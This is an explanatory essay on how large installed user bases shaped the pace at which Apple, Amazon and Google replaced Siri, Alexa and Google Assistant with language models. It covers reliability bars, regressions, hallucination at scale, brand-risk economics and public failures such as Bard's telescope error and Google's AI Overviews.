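# How a large installed user base shapes caution in deploying unreliable language models

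## The assistants, their users and the models meant to replace their software

The voice assistants Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant turn spoken requests into actions or answers. People ask them to start a timer, play a song, switch off a lamp or give tomorrow's weather. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, Amazon released Alexa in 2014, and Google released Google Assistant in 2016. By 2022 each ran on hundreds of millions of phones, speakers and watches.

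On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT could explain, draft and hold a conversation, while the voice assistants could do very little of that. In March 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly called Alexa and similar assistants "dumb as a rock", according to VentureBeat. Apple, Amazon and Google all set out to replace the core of their assistants with a language model, a change referred to here as a *generative upgrade*. The last of the three upgrades reached the public almost four years after ChatGPT, and startups kept releasing chatbots in the meantime.

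One explanation for the wait is the *installed base*, meaning the people and devices already using a product when its maker considers changing it. A startup with a new chatbot has no existing customers to disappoint, but if Apple changes Siri, it could break the alarm that somebody has set through the assistant every night for ten years.

### From a spoken request to an action

Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant all began as *command-based assistants*, which match a request to one of a fixed set of actions that engineers have written. If a user says "set a timer for ten minutes" after the wake word, the device records the request and a speech recogniser converts it to text. A classifier then picks the action that best matches the text, here "start a timer". Engineers call such an action an intent, and they call the blanks that go with it slots. The slot that matters for a timer is the duration,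 so another component finds "ten minutes" in the text and converts it to 600 seconds. The assistant then runs fixed code for that action, using the number 600, and plays a prewritten reply. If the duration is missing, the assistant prompts the user for it, and if no intent matches closely enough, it plays an apology.

The original Alexa handled questions of fact in a similar way. According to The Irish Times' *Amazon races to transplant Alexa's 'brain' with generative AI*, it searched "within a defined universe of facts" for the right response, such as the day's weather or a song in the user's library.

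These assistants make plenty of mistakes. The recogniser and the classifier are statistical programs too, and Malik (2024), a writer and investor in San Francisco, complained that Siri sometimes called the wrong person or garbled his messages because of his accent. An assistant may call the wrong friend or play the wrong song, but it cannot attempt an action that no engineer wrote. Once the recogniser has the words right, the assistant also handles the same words the same way each time, unless the software or the user's settings have changed.

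A language model handles a timer request differently. It processes the request as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Text alone can't start a timer, so engineers put a description of the available functions and the format for calling them before the user's words. If all goes well, the model produces a line such as `set_timer(seconds=600)`. Ordinary code reads the line and starts the timer, and the model then generates the spoken confirmation.

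The advantage of language models is in handling requests that nobody foresaw. Rohit Prasad, Amazon's head scientist for AI, gave VentureBeat the example of a person who says "it's hot in here". A model with no knowledge of the household might suggest a trip to the beach, whereas a model with access to a connected thermostat could turn the temperature down. Apple (2024) used the question "When is Mom's flight landing?", which requires the software to find the flight in an old message or email and check it against live tracking. Engineers could write an intent for either request, but not for every request of this sort.

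The drawback comes from the same mechanism. Most systems pick the next token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same request can get different responses. This is called *nondeterminism*. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after `seconds=` the model gives 98% to "600" and 2% to "10", because the user said "ten". The odds of a correct timer are 49 to 1. Engineers can improve these odds by lowering a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Setting T to 0.5 squares the odds, to 2,401 to 1, and as T approaches zero the system picks the most probable token every time. Even then, small rounding differences between runs on a busy server can change which token it picks when two are almost equally probable.

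A response is a series of such picks, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of each pick. If the right token has a 99.5% chance at each of ten steps, the whole response is right about 95% of the time, since 0.995 to the tenth power is 0.951. A current model would assign the right tokens a much higher probability when setting a timer, but a task with many steps still has more places where an error can occur than a task with one.

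The procedure also does not check whether a sentence is true. Training pushes a model towards plausible text, and a false sentence can be as plausible as a true one. The result is *hallucination*, in which the model presents a false statement as true or a nonexistent object or action as real. A chatbot might cite a court case that never took place. An assistant can fail in more ways because its output is meant to trigger actions. The model may try to control a lamp that the household does not own, call a function that does not exist, or say that a timer is running without having produced the command that starts it.

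Hallucination and nondeterminism are separate faults, and fixing one does not fix the other. With the temperature at zero, a model whose most probable answer is false will repeat that answer every time.

Companies can restore some of the old software's structure around the model. At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple offered app makers a new set of intents for Siri that it described as "pre-defined, trained, and tested". If a photo app adopted the "Apply Filter" intent, a user could ask Siri to apply a cinematic preset to yesterday's picture of Ian. According to The Irish Times in early 2025, Amazon's rebuilt Alexa used several models together, including some to catch hallucinations and inappropriate replies, plus software to translate between the new models and the old system. A fixed list of actions like Apple's stops the device from running an action that does not exist, but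 it does not guarantee that the model picks the right one or that the spoken reply matches what the device did.

### How large the installed bases were

All three companies published large numbers, but each counted something different. Google's figure is the most useful because it counts active users. Shahi (2022) wrote in *Google Assistant's new updates make it easier than ever*, a post from the October before ChatGPT appeared, that "more than 700 million people" used Google Assistant every month. In 2018 Google had instead reported 500 million devices. VentureBeat's *Google Assistant is now on over 500 million devices* pointed out that one person may own several, so the number of users was probably lower.

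By May 2023 customers had bought "well over half a billion Alexa-enabled devices", according to Amazon (2023), a sales total that includes devices no longer in use. That September, Prasad told VentureBeat of "hundreds of millions of customers" and, separately, of more than half a billion devices sold. A later figure of 600 million is sometimes reported as devices and sometimes as customers. It is safer to read it as devices, since it fits as the next step in that count.

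The best count of Siri devices dates from 2018, when Apple (2018) reported that Siri was in active use on "over half a billion devices". The trade site Voicebot stressed in *Apple Siri Devices Total 500 Million. This is Not Users. But Still* (2018) that this was a count of devices, not people. Closer to ChatGPT's release, Apple (2023) reported more than 2 billion active devices at the end of 2022, but that figure covers all of its hardware, so it gives only a rough ceiling on Siri's reach and says little about how much people used it. In 2024, Malik compared Siri's 1.5 billion daily requests with an estimated 2.2 billion devices, or about 0.7 requests per device per day. By September 2026, a few days before the old Siri's replacement came out, an Apple vice president put the number at over 2.5 billion requests a day, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple* (2026) recorded.

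Comparable figures exist only for the United States. EMARKETER's *How big is the voice assistant market?* estimated that 142 million people there, 42.1% of the population, would use a voice assistant in 2022. It put Google Assistant at 24.2% of the population, Siri at 23.0% and Alexa at 21.2%, or roughly 82, 78 and 72 million people. (The accompanying text ranks Amazon second, although the percentages place it third, but the gaps are small.) The three shares add up to 68.4%, so the average user of voice assistants had at least 1.6 of them. Many of these people therefore already had a second assistant to turn to if the first one got worse.

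So on the American numbers the installed bases were of similar size, and size alone cannot explain why one company took longer than another.

### The dates

The table gives each lag in months from ChatGPT's release, to the nearest month.

| Date | Event | Months after ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| March 2023 | Google opens its chatbot Bard to people on a waitlist | 4 |
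| May 2023 | Google drops Bard's waitlist | 5 |
| September 2023 | Amazon previews a generative Alexa | 10 |
| February 2024 | Google lets Android users choose Gemini, Bard's successor, in place of Google Assistant | 14 |
| 10 June 2024 | Apple promises a new Siri | 18 |
| 7 March 2025 | Apple postpones the new Siri | 27 |
| Late March 2025 | Amazon begins to release Alexa+, its generative upgrade | 28 |
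| 4 September 2026 | Google begins to remove Google Assistant from phones | 45 |
| 14 September 2026 | Apple releases Siri AI, its generative upgrade, in iOS 27 | 45 |

The two entries at 45 months mark different stages, the end of Google's replacement and the start of Apple's release. Google had first planned to remove its old assistant in 2025 (Li, 2026, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*), and from September 2026 it took away the choice to go back. People whose phones fell short of Gemini's requirements could still keep the old assistant for the time being (Sharma, 2026, *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*). Apple released Siri AI as a beta, in English (Apple, 2026), and users had to join a waitlist for it (MacRumors, 2026, *Reminder*). In a *staged release* like this one, a company makes a product available to successive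 groups, often by invitation, waitlist or opt-in, before everyone gets it. The upgrade also missed much of the installed base, since it needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer and was unavailable in China and, at first, on iPhones in the European Union (Apple, 2026, *WWDC26*).

A fairer comparison uses the date when some existing users could first get the generative version. By that measure, Google took 14 months, Amazon 28 and Apple 45.

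Comparing Bard with Google Assistant holds the company constant. Bard was a new chatbot with no installed base. Google released it after four months and had opened it to over 180 countries by May 2023, 9to5Google (2023) reported. Google Assistant, with 700 million monthly users, got a language model ten months after Bard did, as an option, and Google waited another two and a half years before it began to make the change compulsory. This delay is what one would expect if existing users make a company careful, but also if an assistant is harder to build than a chatbot because it has to control devices such as lights as well as talk.

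At both Amazon and Apple, most of the delay came after a public announcement. Amazon showed its new Alexa after 10 months and took another 18 to release it. Apple promised an improved Siri after 18 months and took another 27 to deliver it. According to *Apple debuts Siri AI at WWDC* (Nolan, 2026), Siri AI fulfilled improvements that the company had first promised in 2024. When Apple postponed the features, it said they would take "longer than we thought" (Axios, *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025). This timing doesn't fit well with the idea that both companies looked at language models in 2022 and calmly decided to wait, though a company can announce in haste and become careful later.

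The dates alone are not enough to establish what caused these lags, and it is also unclear whether the cause restrains companies in a way that matters for safety. One possible cause is the installed base. A company with many existing users may fear *regressions*, tasks that worked before an update and fail after it, and so set a high *reliability bar*, the success rate it requires of a feature before releasing it. It may also be concerned about *brand risk*, the expected loss of trust and business across all of its products when one of them fails in public. Another possibility is that the companies wanted to release much sooner but couldn't build a product that worked.

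Whether a company holds back out of caution or inability matters considerably for safety. Fear of angry customers or a damaged name is an *informal safety pressure*, a reason for caution that comes from customers, reputation or possible lawsuits rather than from a safety rule. Such pressure would affect the companies with the most users most strongly, and it would need no regulator. A company whose only obstacle is engineering will release its product as soon as the engineering works. Even real caution could be narrow, because users complain only about the failures they notice. Someone whose alarm fails to ring finds out the next morning, but someone who gets a plausible false answer about a medicine may never find out.

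## The view that an assistant already in use must work almost every time

In January 2025, two years into the rebuilding of Alexa, Rohit Prasad said in The Irish Times that "hallucinations have to be close to zero" in the new version, and that the industry had yet to solve the problem. An Amazon employee said the assistant as a whole had to be reliable "close to 100 per cent of the time", and that this was why Amazon, Apple and Google were all "shipping slowly and incrementally". Anish Kattukaran, the chief product officer for Google's home devices, said in Gizmodo's *Voice Assistants Are Begging for a Do-Over* that simple commands have to "work 10 out of 10 times".

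When Amazon launched Alexa+, it wrote that inconsistent or invented answers "can work in some instances for chat", but not when the software controls devices in someone's home. On this view, OpenAI could release ChatGPT at once because people tolerate a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, but Amazon could not do the same with Alexa.

All of these people worked for companies that were late, and caution is a more comfortable explanation for that than inability. But their argument can be examined without relying on their word.

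### Errors at scale

Nobody quoted above put a number on "close to", so the figures in this example are assumed. If 600 million Alexa devices each received three requests a day and 0.1% of requests went wrong, there would be 1.8 million errors a day out of 1.8 billion requests. A startup with a million users and the same usage and error rates would have 3,000 errors a day.

Three requests a day is probably a little high. *How Amazon blew Alexa’s shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that customers used Alexa "tens of millions of times every hour". The assumed rate comes to 75 million an hour, near the top of that range. At 20 million an hour, the errors would fall to 480,000 a day, which is still 160 times the startup's total. A former senior member of the Alexa team made a similar point to The Irish Times, saying that invented answers "could happen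 large numbers of times per day" at Amazon's scale.

Amazon's larger total of errors doesn't yet show that it should be more careful than the startup. In both cases, each user meets an error about once every 333 days. Amazon has 600 times as many errors because it has 600 times as many users, and it also has 600 times as many requests that go right. If 0.1% is an acceptable risk for one person who uses a chatbot, it isn't obvious why it becomes unacceptable when 600 million people run the same risk. Supporters of the view still have to explain why an error matters more for existing users, or why the total matters in itself.

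### What existing users have to lose

One difference between a new chatbot and an assistant already in use is that the chatbot's users chose to try something experimental. Someone who bought a speaker in 2017 to play the radio did not, and if Amazon replaces the software overnight, that person bears the risk without having asked for the benefit. This objection seems right, but it supports letting people choose, not making everyone wait. Google gave people that choice when it made Gemini optional on Android phones, and a staged opt-in release would have answered the objection at Amazon and Apple too.

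A stronger reason is that existing users have learned what the old product can do. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens when an update disturbs this knowledge. They paid online workers to label objects as defective or not, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Workers could accept the advice, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves and earn nothing. The program's mistakes followed a pattern, so workers could learn when to trust it. It might fail on every blue square, for example. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update added no new kinds of mistake, but if it added some, they did worse than workers whose program had stayed at 80%.

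Under these payoffs, a more accurate program can lower a worker's earnings. A worker who has learned exactly when the original program is right accepts its advice on those 80% of objects and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. In the extreme case, all of the updated program's mistakes, 15% of objects, fall where the original was right. If the worker's habits don't change, the advice they accept is right on 65% of objects and wrong on 15%, and average earnings drop to 0.2 cents. A new worker would avoid this loss because they have no habits from the original program.

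The experiment was artificial, and its penalties were deliberately steep. Performance also stabilized again once workers had learned the new pattern, so part of the loss in performance came from the transition. Still, the situation is like that of someone who no longer checks whether the alarm is set because it always has been.

Machine learning researchers count regressions example by example and call each one a negative flip. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old Alexa handled 95% of requests correctly and the new one handles 98%. The error rate has fallen from 5% to 2%. But if none of the new errors overlap with the old ones, 2% of requests have stopped working, or 36 million a day on the assumptions above, while 90 million a day have started to work. The average shows only the net gain, even though a household whose bedtime routine is among the 36 million would notice only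 that it had stopped working.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), a team of six Apple employees and an Apple intern, studied this problem in *MUSCLE*. Whenever they moved a task from one language model to its successor, they found negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, even though they had repeated the same training for the task. They then trained an extra component to imitate the new model where the component's own predictions were right and the old model where they were wrong, which cut negative flips by up to 40%. They also argued that if a new model can't correct the old one's mistakes, it should preferably repeat them, because users have found ways around the familiar ones. The paper isn't about Siri, so it can't establish that such worries delayed it, but it suggests that people at Apple took regressions seriously as a technical problem.

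### Rare disasters

Handling more requests also makes a spectacular failure more likely. If each request has probability *p* of failing spectacularly, the chance of at least one such failure in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a billion, Amazon, with 1.8 billion requests a day, would have an 83% chance of a spectacular failure on the first day, while the startup, with 3 million, would have a 0.3% chance.

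Testing is unlikely to reveal such a failure beforehand. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion event, a company needs about 3 billion test requests, which would take 10,000 testers making three requests a day 274 years. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast rare failures from smaller tests. A model that responds safely to a test query may still have a small probability of giving a dangerous response, and this probability can be measured even if the dangerous response never appears. The researchers measured this probability for many queries, took the ten highest values and extrapolated to the higher values that a larger set of queries would contain. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method is useful, but those forecasts covered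 a hundredfold increase, and going from 10,000 testers to 600 million devices is a 60,000-fold increase.

However, the startup also has a 67% chance of its own disaster within a year, because it handles about 1.1 billion requests in that time. If Amazon spent two more years making the failure ten times rarer, it would still have a 16% chance of seeing one on the first day and a 72% chance in the first week. Delay is worth something because it makes disasters less frequent, but at this scale no realistic delay prevents the first one. How much the first one matters depends on whether it harms more than the person it happens to, for instance by damaging the company's reputation.

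### How errors build up inside a request

So far the error rate has been an assumption. Amazon's engineers explained why it was hard to reduce in a 2025 conference talk. Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. One speaker, Sai Rupanagudi, asks Alexa+ to tell him if his dog Daisy has not been fed by noon. His colleague Luu Tran, an engineer, described how the language model handles such a request. It first chooses a service, such as notifications, reminders or calendars. It then picks one of that service's functions and fills in the parameters, such as the time, the condition to check, how often to check it, whom to notify and the text of the message.

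The chances of success multiply across these steps, as they do across the tokens of a response. If a request takes five steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, all five succeed about 95% of the time, so about one request in twenty fails. For the whole request to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step would need to succeed 99.98% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that later steps don't repair earlier ones. The second assumption is probably close to true for the choice of service, since Tran called this the most difficult step and said mistakes there were very hard to recover from.

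The team at first improved accuracy by adding examples to the prompt, each pairing something a user might say with the correct function call. Whenever they found a bug, they added another example. Eventually accuracy fell because the prompt was too long and some examples conflicted, so they had to remove many of them. Tran compared the work to "squeezing a balloon". A list of the lights in the house helped the model when a user wanted the lights on, but made it worse at playing music.

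Former employees had described the same pattern to Goldman a year and a half earlier, but in training instead of prompts. After the home devices team trained the model on its own data and the music team then did the same, the model got better at music and worse at lights. A machine learning scientist called tuning one model for a dozen such areas "almost a lottery". The agreement matters because the accounts come from people with different motives. Tran was presenting a finished product at his employer's conference, and Goldman's sources had left the company, many of them unhappy with it.

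Hallucination in this system meant trying to control devices that didn't exist. Rupanagudi described a model that responds to a remark about the dark by trying to turn on a light that isn't there. In Tran's example, a house has five speakers, but the model makes up 67 and sends the music to one that doesn't exist, so nobody hears anything. Giving the model an accurate list of devices is the obvious remedy, but it lengthens the prompt, and a long prompt caused the music problem.

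The need for speed limited the remedies further. Models often do better if they write out their reasoning before acting, but they take far longer to generate text than to read it, and people expect a light to come on almost instantly. The team therefore switched off written reasoning in the customer version. A chatbot can show its text word by word while the user waits, so its makers had less need to trade accuracy for speed.

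Nondeterminism was the hardest property to settle, because the team wanted to remove it in some places and keep it in others. For lights and music, Tran said, getting it right "most of the time" was not acceptable. But as the engineers tuned the system for efficiency and consistency, it became "more and more robotic", and they had to undo some of the tuning. The assistant should respond to "Turn on the lights" the same way every time but vary its replies to "I'm bored". A single reliability bar for the whole assistant makes little sense because what counts as a failure depends on the request.

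There is also some evidence that the bar stopped a release. The generative Alexa that Amazon showed in September 2023 "didn't meet the go/no-go criteria", a former employee told Goldman, and a former manager blamed the difficulty of keeping the old functions working alongside the new conversational features. (An Amazon spokesperson called the former employees' details "dated".) These accounts are better evidence than Prasad's statement because they concern a decision and not just an aspiration. But they don't show how high the criteria were, since a product that works badly enough would fail even a low bar.

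### Requests that look easy

The most precise statement of the view is in *From Demo to Production* (Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam, 2026), by three Amazon employees who worked on video search for Alexa+, which finds something to watch on a Fire TV or an Echo Show. They argue that customers judge a response by how hard the request looks to them. Customers who ask for a film for date night know the request is vague and will forgive a poor suggestion, but asking for a programme by name seems trivial to them, so the search has to be both right and fast. According to the paper, requests by name must never fail.

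A request that looks simple can still be hard for the software. The recogniser may turn *Life is Ruff* into "Life is Rough", or the microphone may cut off and leave "Catch me if you". People also misremember titles, asking for "Jurassic Park Rebirth" when they mean *Jurassic World Rebirth*, and an exact search may return the wrong film with high confidence. Such cases are a small share of all requests, so they barely affect an average weighted by traffic. Mehta and colleagues deliberately built test sets with a larger share of them than real traffic has.

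They used a language model to grade the search results, after comparing its judgement with that of three human experts on 281 queries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the model's agreement with the three experts was 0.95, 0.88 and 0.87. The experts' agreement with each other was between 0.83 and 0.88, so the model was about as good a judge as another expert would have been.

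Each search is scored with nDCG@5, which adds up the relevance of the first five results, giving less credit to those further down the list, and divides the total by the score of the best possible order. If only one title is relevant, a common version of the formula gives 1 when that title comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0 when it is missing from the top five. The table compares a version of Alexa+ built for speed with one that also runs a more flexible search in parallel, as a backup if the fast search finds no convincing match. The scores and the required quality are from Mehta and colleagues.

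| Type of request | Required quality | Built for speed | With second search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple search, such as by genre or actor | Near-perfect | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Words garbled by speech recognition | Near-perfect | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Misremembered title | Near-perfect | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Search by tone or plot | Tolerant | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Search where age limits matter | Zero tolerance | 0.60 | 0.90 |

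On requests that look easy but aren't, the overall score rose from 0.51 to 0.70, a large improvement but still far from "near-perfect". The scores are not success rates, and the test sets are harder than everyday use, so 0.70 does not mean that 30% of customers got the wrong film. But Amazon had released Alexa+ well before this paper appeared, and by its own employees' measure the product still fell short on the requests that supposedly must never fail. The requirement looks more like an engineering target than a condition that every feature met before release. The paper compares only two versions of Alexa+, so it doesn't show whether the old Alexa did better or worse.

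Before searching, the system labels the parts of a request, marking "Marvel" as a franchise, for example. The team expected a large general model to help most at this stage, but it helped least. Small models trained for the task were about 20% more accurate. They also gave the same labels across repeated runs and rewordings 99.5% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the general model. The general model's labels therefore changed about eleven times as often, sometimes turning "Marvel" into the title of a film. The team concluded that it should handle easy requests with small models and ordinary database searches, and use a large language model only when these weren't enough. This policy also kept most searches to between 200 and 300 milliseconds and made them far cheaper.

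The team enforced age limits even more strictly. The software removes unsuitable titles before the language model ranks the rest, and the model can't invent a title because it can choose only from the catalogue. These restrictions keep certain mistakes from reaching the customer, so the team did not wait for a model that never made mistakes.

### How often the old assistants failed

The strict bar is a company's own choice. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's guidance on running large services, advises against trying to build anything that never fails. Each further improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before, and it takes engineers away from new features. The right target depends on what users expect, what competitors offer and whether people pay. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower target than its business products, because YouTube was changing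 quickly and new features mattered more. The chapter is about whether a service responds, not whether its answers are true, but the same reasoning applies to accuracy. A company with hundreds of millions of users can decide to accept more errors in return for faster progress.

Users of voice assistants can hardly have been accustomed to near-perfect answers. When the investment firm Loup Ventures put 800 questions to the assistants on phones in 2019, Google Assistant answered 92.9% correctly, Siri 83.1% and Alexa 79.8%, according to ETCentric's *Google Assistant Wins Top Spot in Loup Ventures IQ Test* (2019). RAIN News' *Google Assistant tops smart speaker IQ test from Loup Ventures* reported figures of 88%, 75% and 73% from the firm's test of smart speakers.

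Results in real homes were worse. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Alexa speakers in the homes of 15 older adults or couples for four weeks, with a device that recorded each exchange and the ten seconds after it. Of 2,552 requests, 24.76% went wrong. The rate may be high partly because older people tend to have more trouble with voice software and most of these participants were new to it. It also includes 72 user mistakes, such as calling the speaker "Alexis". Even so, Alexa mishandled 16% of all requests after hearing them correctly. *VoiceAlign* (2026) found a similar failure rate, 26.9% of commands, for an older voice interface used to correct text. Adding a layer that adapted the commands before the interface received them cut the rate to 13.7%.

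Mahmood and colleagues' participants seem to have found these failures tolerable. At the end of the study, 12 of the 15 households chose to keep the speaker rather than take its value, about $50, in cash. This fits poorly with the claim by Mehta and colleagues that a single slow or unheard response teaches people to give up on voice altogether, for which their paper offers no data on users. It also weakens the case for requiring a very low error rate in the language model. Speech recognition errors alone spoiled 6% of requests in the homes, and at that rate few people would notice whether the model failed on one request in 1,000 or one in 500.

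Defenders of the strict bar can reasonably reply that the averages mix very different tasks. In the same homes, Alexa succeeded on every request for the time of day, 99% of calls and messages, 95% of direct commands and 90% of timers, but only 57% of general questions. People adapt to such differences. In interviews for *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023), six of 15 Alexa users preferred to keep to simple tasks, and one of them mostly used the same five or six functions because complicated requests went wrong. After years of this, the requests that existing users still make are largely the ones the old assistant handles well, so an upgrade has little room to improve them and could make many of them fail.

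The reply is only partly successful, because even some basic functions were unreliable. One in ten timer requests did not succeed, and the researchers counted only 49% of reminder requests as successes. Most of the reminder errors, 69 of 88, came when people tried to stop a ringing reminder, often with a phrase such as "thank you" or "I got it" that the software did not recognise as a command. A language model should be good at interpreting such phrases. Partway through the study, the researchers gave participants access to ChatGPT through the speaker, and 69% of those exchanges succeeded, compared with 57% of ordinary questions to Alexa. With only 64 ChatGPT exchanges, the difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that users were better off with the old system for everything.

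The view holds up only in a narrower form, that a short list of familiar tasks should not get worse. A company can meet that requirement without perfecting a language model first, by leaving those tasks to simpler software. Google did something similar on its speakers. Gizmodo reported that a pared-down model handles lights and timers, and the user says "let's chat" to reach the more capable one. At Amazon, a former manager told Goldman that he had come to think the company would need to run the old and new systems side by side for a time. When he lost his job in November 2023, the instruction from his superiors was still to "burn the bridge with the old Alexa AI model". Keeping both systems has risks, since something has to decide which of them gets each request, and Tran found that step hardest. But the option of keeping both means that some of Amazon's delay came from the decision to replace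 everything at once rather than from what its users required.

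## The view that a trusted company has more to lose

At a staff meeting in December 2022, a Google employee asked whether not releasing the company's own chatbot had been a "missed opportunity for Google, considering we've had LaMDA for a while". Google had announced LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". CNBC reported the exchange.

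Dean was thinking mainly of Google Search, whose results billions of people rely on. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* quotes him as saying that "factuality issues are really important" for anything resembling search. He joked that a language model might tell people that elephants "lay the largest eggs", according to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022). Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that executives worried such mistakes would make people trust Google's existing products less. Until then Google had let the public try LaMDA only through an app with a few structured demonstrations.

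The demand for near-perfect reliability in timers and lights concerns people who use the product that fails, whereas Dean worried about people who use anything else with Google's name on it. The former Alexa team member who warned of frequent invented answers similarly feared that they would damage Amazon's brand, according to a Financial Times article that The Irish Times republished.

Dean's explanation is somewhat more credible because he was speaking to colleagues rather than customers. But he was also defending a decision to employees who thought Google had missed its chance, and caution was a flattering reason to give. The worry also predates ChatGPT, which is better evidence that it was real. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned investors in its annual report of February 2019 that products using AI could harm its brands.

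### Reputation as a bond

Economists have long tried to explain why a company would protect its reputation even if no law required it to. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a product whose quality buyers can judge only after buying it. The seller can promise high quality, deliver low quality and keep the difference. In the model this works only once, because every buyer then hears about it and stops buying. The seller has a financial reason to be honest only if it earns more than its costs on each honest sale, so that it has future profits to lose. Those profits work like a bond, a sum the seller forfeits if it breaks its promise.

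Rasmusen's *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* gives a simpler version in which the condition is easy to calculate. Suppose a poor product costs $10 to make, a good one costs $12, and the interest rate is 5% per period. At a price of $12.10, an honest seller makes 10 cents per customer every period, which is worth $2 today (0.10/0.05). A seller that cheats makes $2.10 per customer at the end of one period and nothing afterwards, which is also worth $2. Honesty is more profitable at any price above $12.10.

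The number of customers does not change the result of this calculation. A company with 600 million customers has 600 times as much to lose as a company with one million, but it also saves 600 times as much by lowering quality. So the theory does not imply that a company becomes careful simply because it is large. Klein and Leffler do mention one advantage of size, which is that when word of poor quality spreads imperfectly, it reaches a large company's customers sooner, because their friends and relatives are more likely to have bought from the same company.

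Sharing a name between products makes much more difference. In a 1988 paper on umbrella branding (selling several products under one name), the management scholar Birger Wernerfelt argued that a company putting a trusted name on a new product posts a bond, because buyers will think less of the old product if the new one is bad. A company that knows its new product is poor should therefore sell it under another name. According to a passage quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Brand Alliances as Signals of Product Quality*, "sending a false signal" leaves the sender worse off than sending none. In *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality* (2012), Wernerfelt looked back on this work and doubted that the manager of an old product would ever be happy to see its name on a new one, partly because of the risk to the old product.

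There is some evidence that damage spreads this way. Rasmusen cites a study of supermarket scanner data in which a food company put the name of a successful product on a new one that failed. Existing buyers of the original product then bought less of it.

A company that uses one name for all its products puts the profits from all of them at risk when it releases one early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes $100 billion a year in profit from its existing products and would gain $1 billion by releasing a chatbot early. A 10% chance of losing 10% of one year's existing profits would cancel the gain. A startup with the same chatbot and no other products would have no existing profits to lose.

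If this view is right, Apple, Amazon and Google should be slowest to put a language model into products with their best-known names, and quicker to release one under a new name. Google did release Bard before upgrading Google Assistant, although this could also be because an assistant is harder to build. Google also tried to keep Bard separate from Search. In March 2023, it told employees who were asking about its plans for AI and search that Bard was a companion and not search (Mollman, 2023).

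This view does not clearly predict that startups will be less cautious. Klein and Leffler point out that a company expecting to grow has more future profits at stake than its current sales indicate. OpenAI had few customers in November 2022, but if its leaders expected hundreds of millions, a ruined reputation would have cost the company a great deal.

How much OpenAI had promised seems to matter more than how few customers it had. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller loses its bond by delivering less than buyers were led to expect. BGR noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote soon after ChatGPT's release that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". Someone who had read that could hardly feel cheated by a false answer. Google could put a similar warning on a new chatbot, but it could not easily put one on Search, and Amazon could not easily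 tell people to stop relying on their alarms.

An installed base can also leave a trusted company with less to lose. Rasmusen shows that a monopolist can be more tempted to cut quality than a firm with competitors, because some customers will go on buying the poor version. A household with five Alexa speakers and a set of lamps connected to them is in a similar position. It can leave only at some expense, and Amazon knows this. How much a trusted company has to lose therefore depends on whether people leave after a failure.

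### Three public failures

The best-known test of this view came two months after Dean's remarks. Google had by then begun to change course and had told an AI team to prioritize making a rival to ChatGPT, Fortune (2023) noted. In February 2023 it advertised Bard on Twitter with a short animation in which someone asks which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Google responded that the mistake showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process", ForkLog reported. Concern for its brand had not been enough to make Google check a factual claim in its own advertisement.

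Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value in a day, as Olson (2023) reported in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*. *Alphabet shares dive after Google’s chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023), a Reuters report in The EastAfrican, attributed the fall to both the chatbot's false statement about a telescope and a disappointing Google event in Paris that day, which together fed investors' fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9%, with trading at nearly three times its usual volume, while Microsoft's rose by about 3%.

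Investors may have sold because Bard was unreliable or because Google seemed to be behind, and nobody can tell how much of the $100 billion loss came from each. Concern about reliability gave Google a reason to wait, while concern about falling behind gave it a reason to hurry. Alphabet's shares were back above their earlier price within about three months.

The second failure affected Search, the product that Dean had most wanted to protect. In May 2024 Google began showing people in the United States AI Overviews, answers written by a language model, above the ordinary search results. Within days users were sharing absurd answers. One recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, an idea taken from an old joke on the forum Reddit. Another repeated advice from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* to eat a small rock every day.

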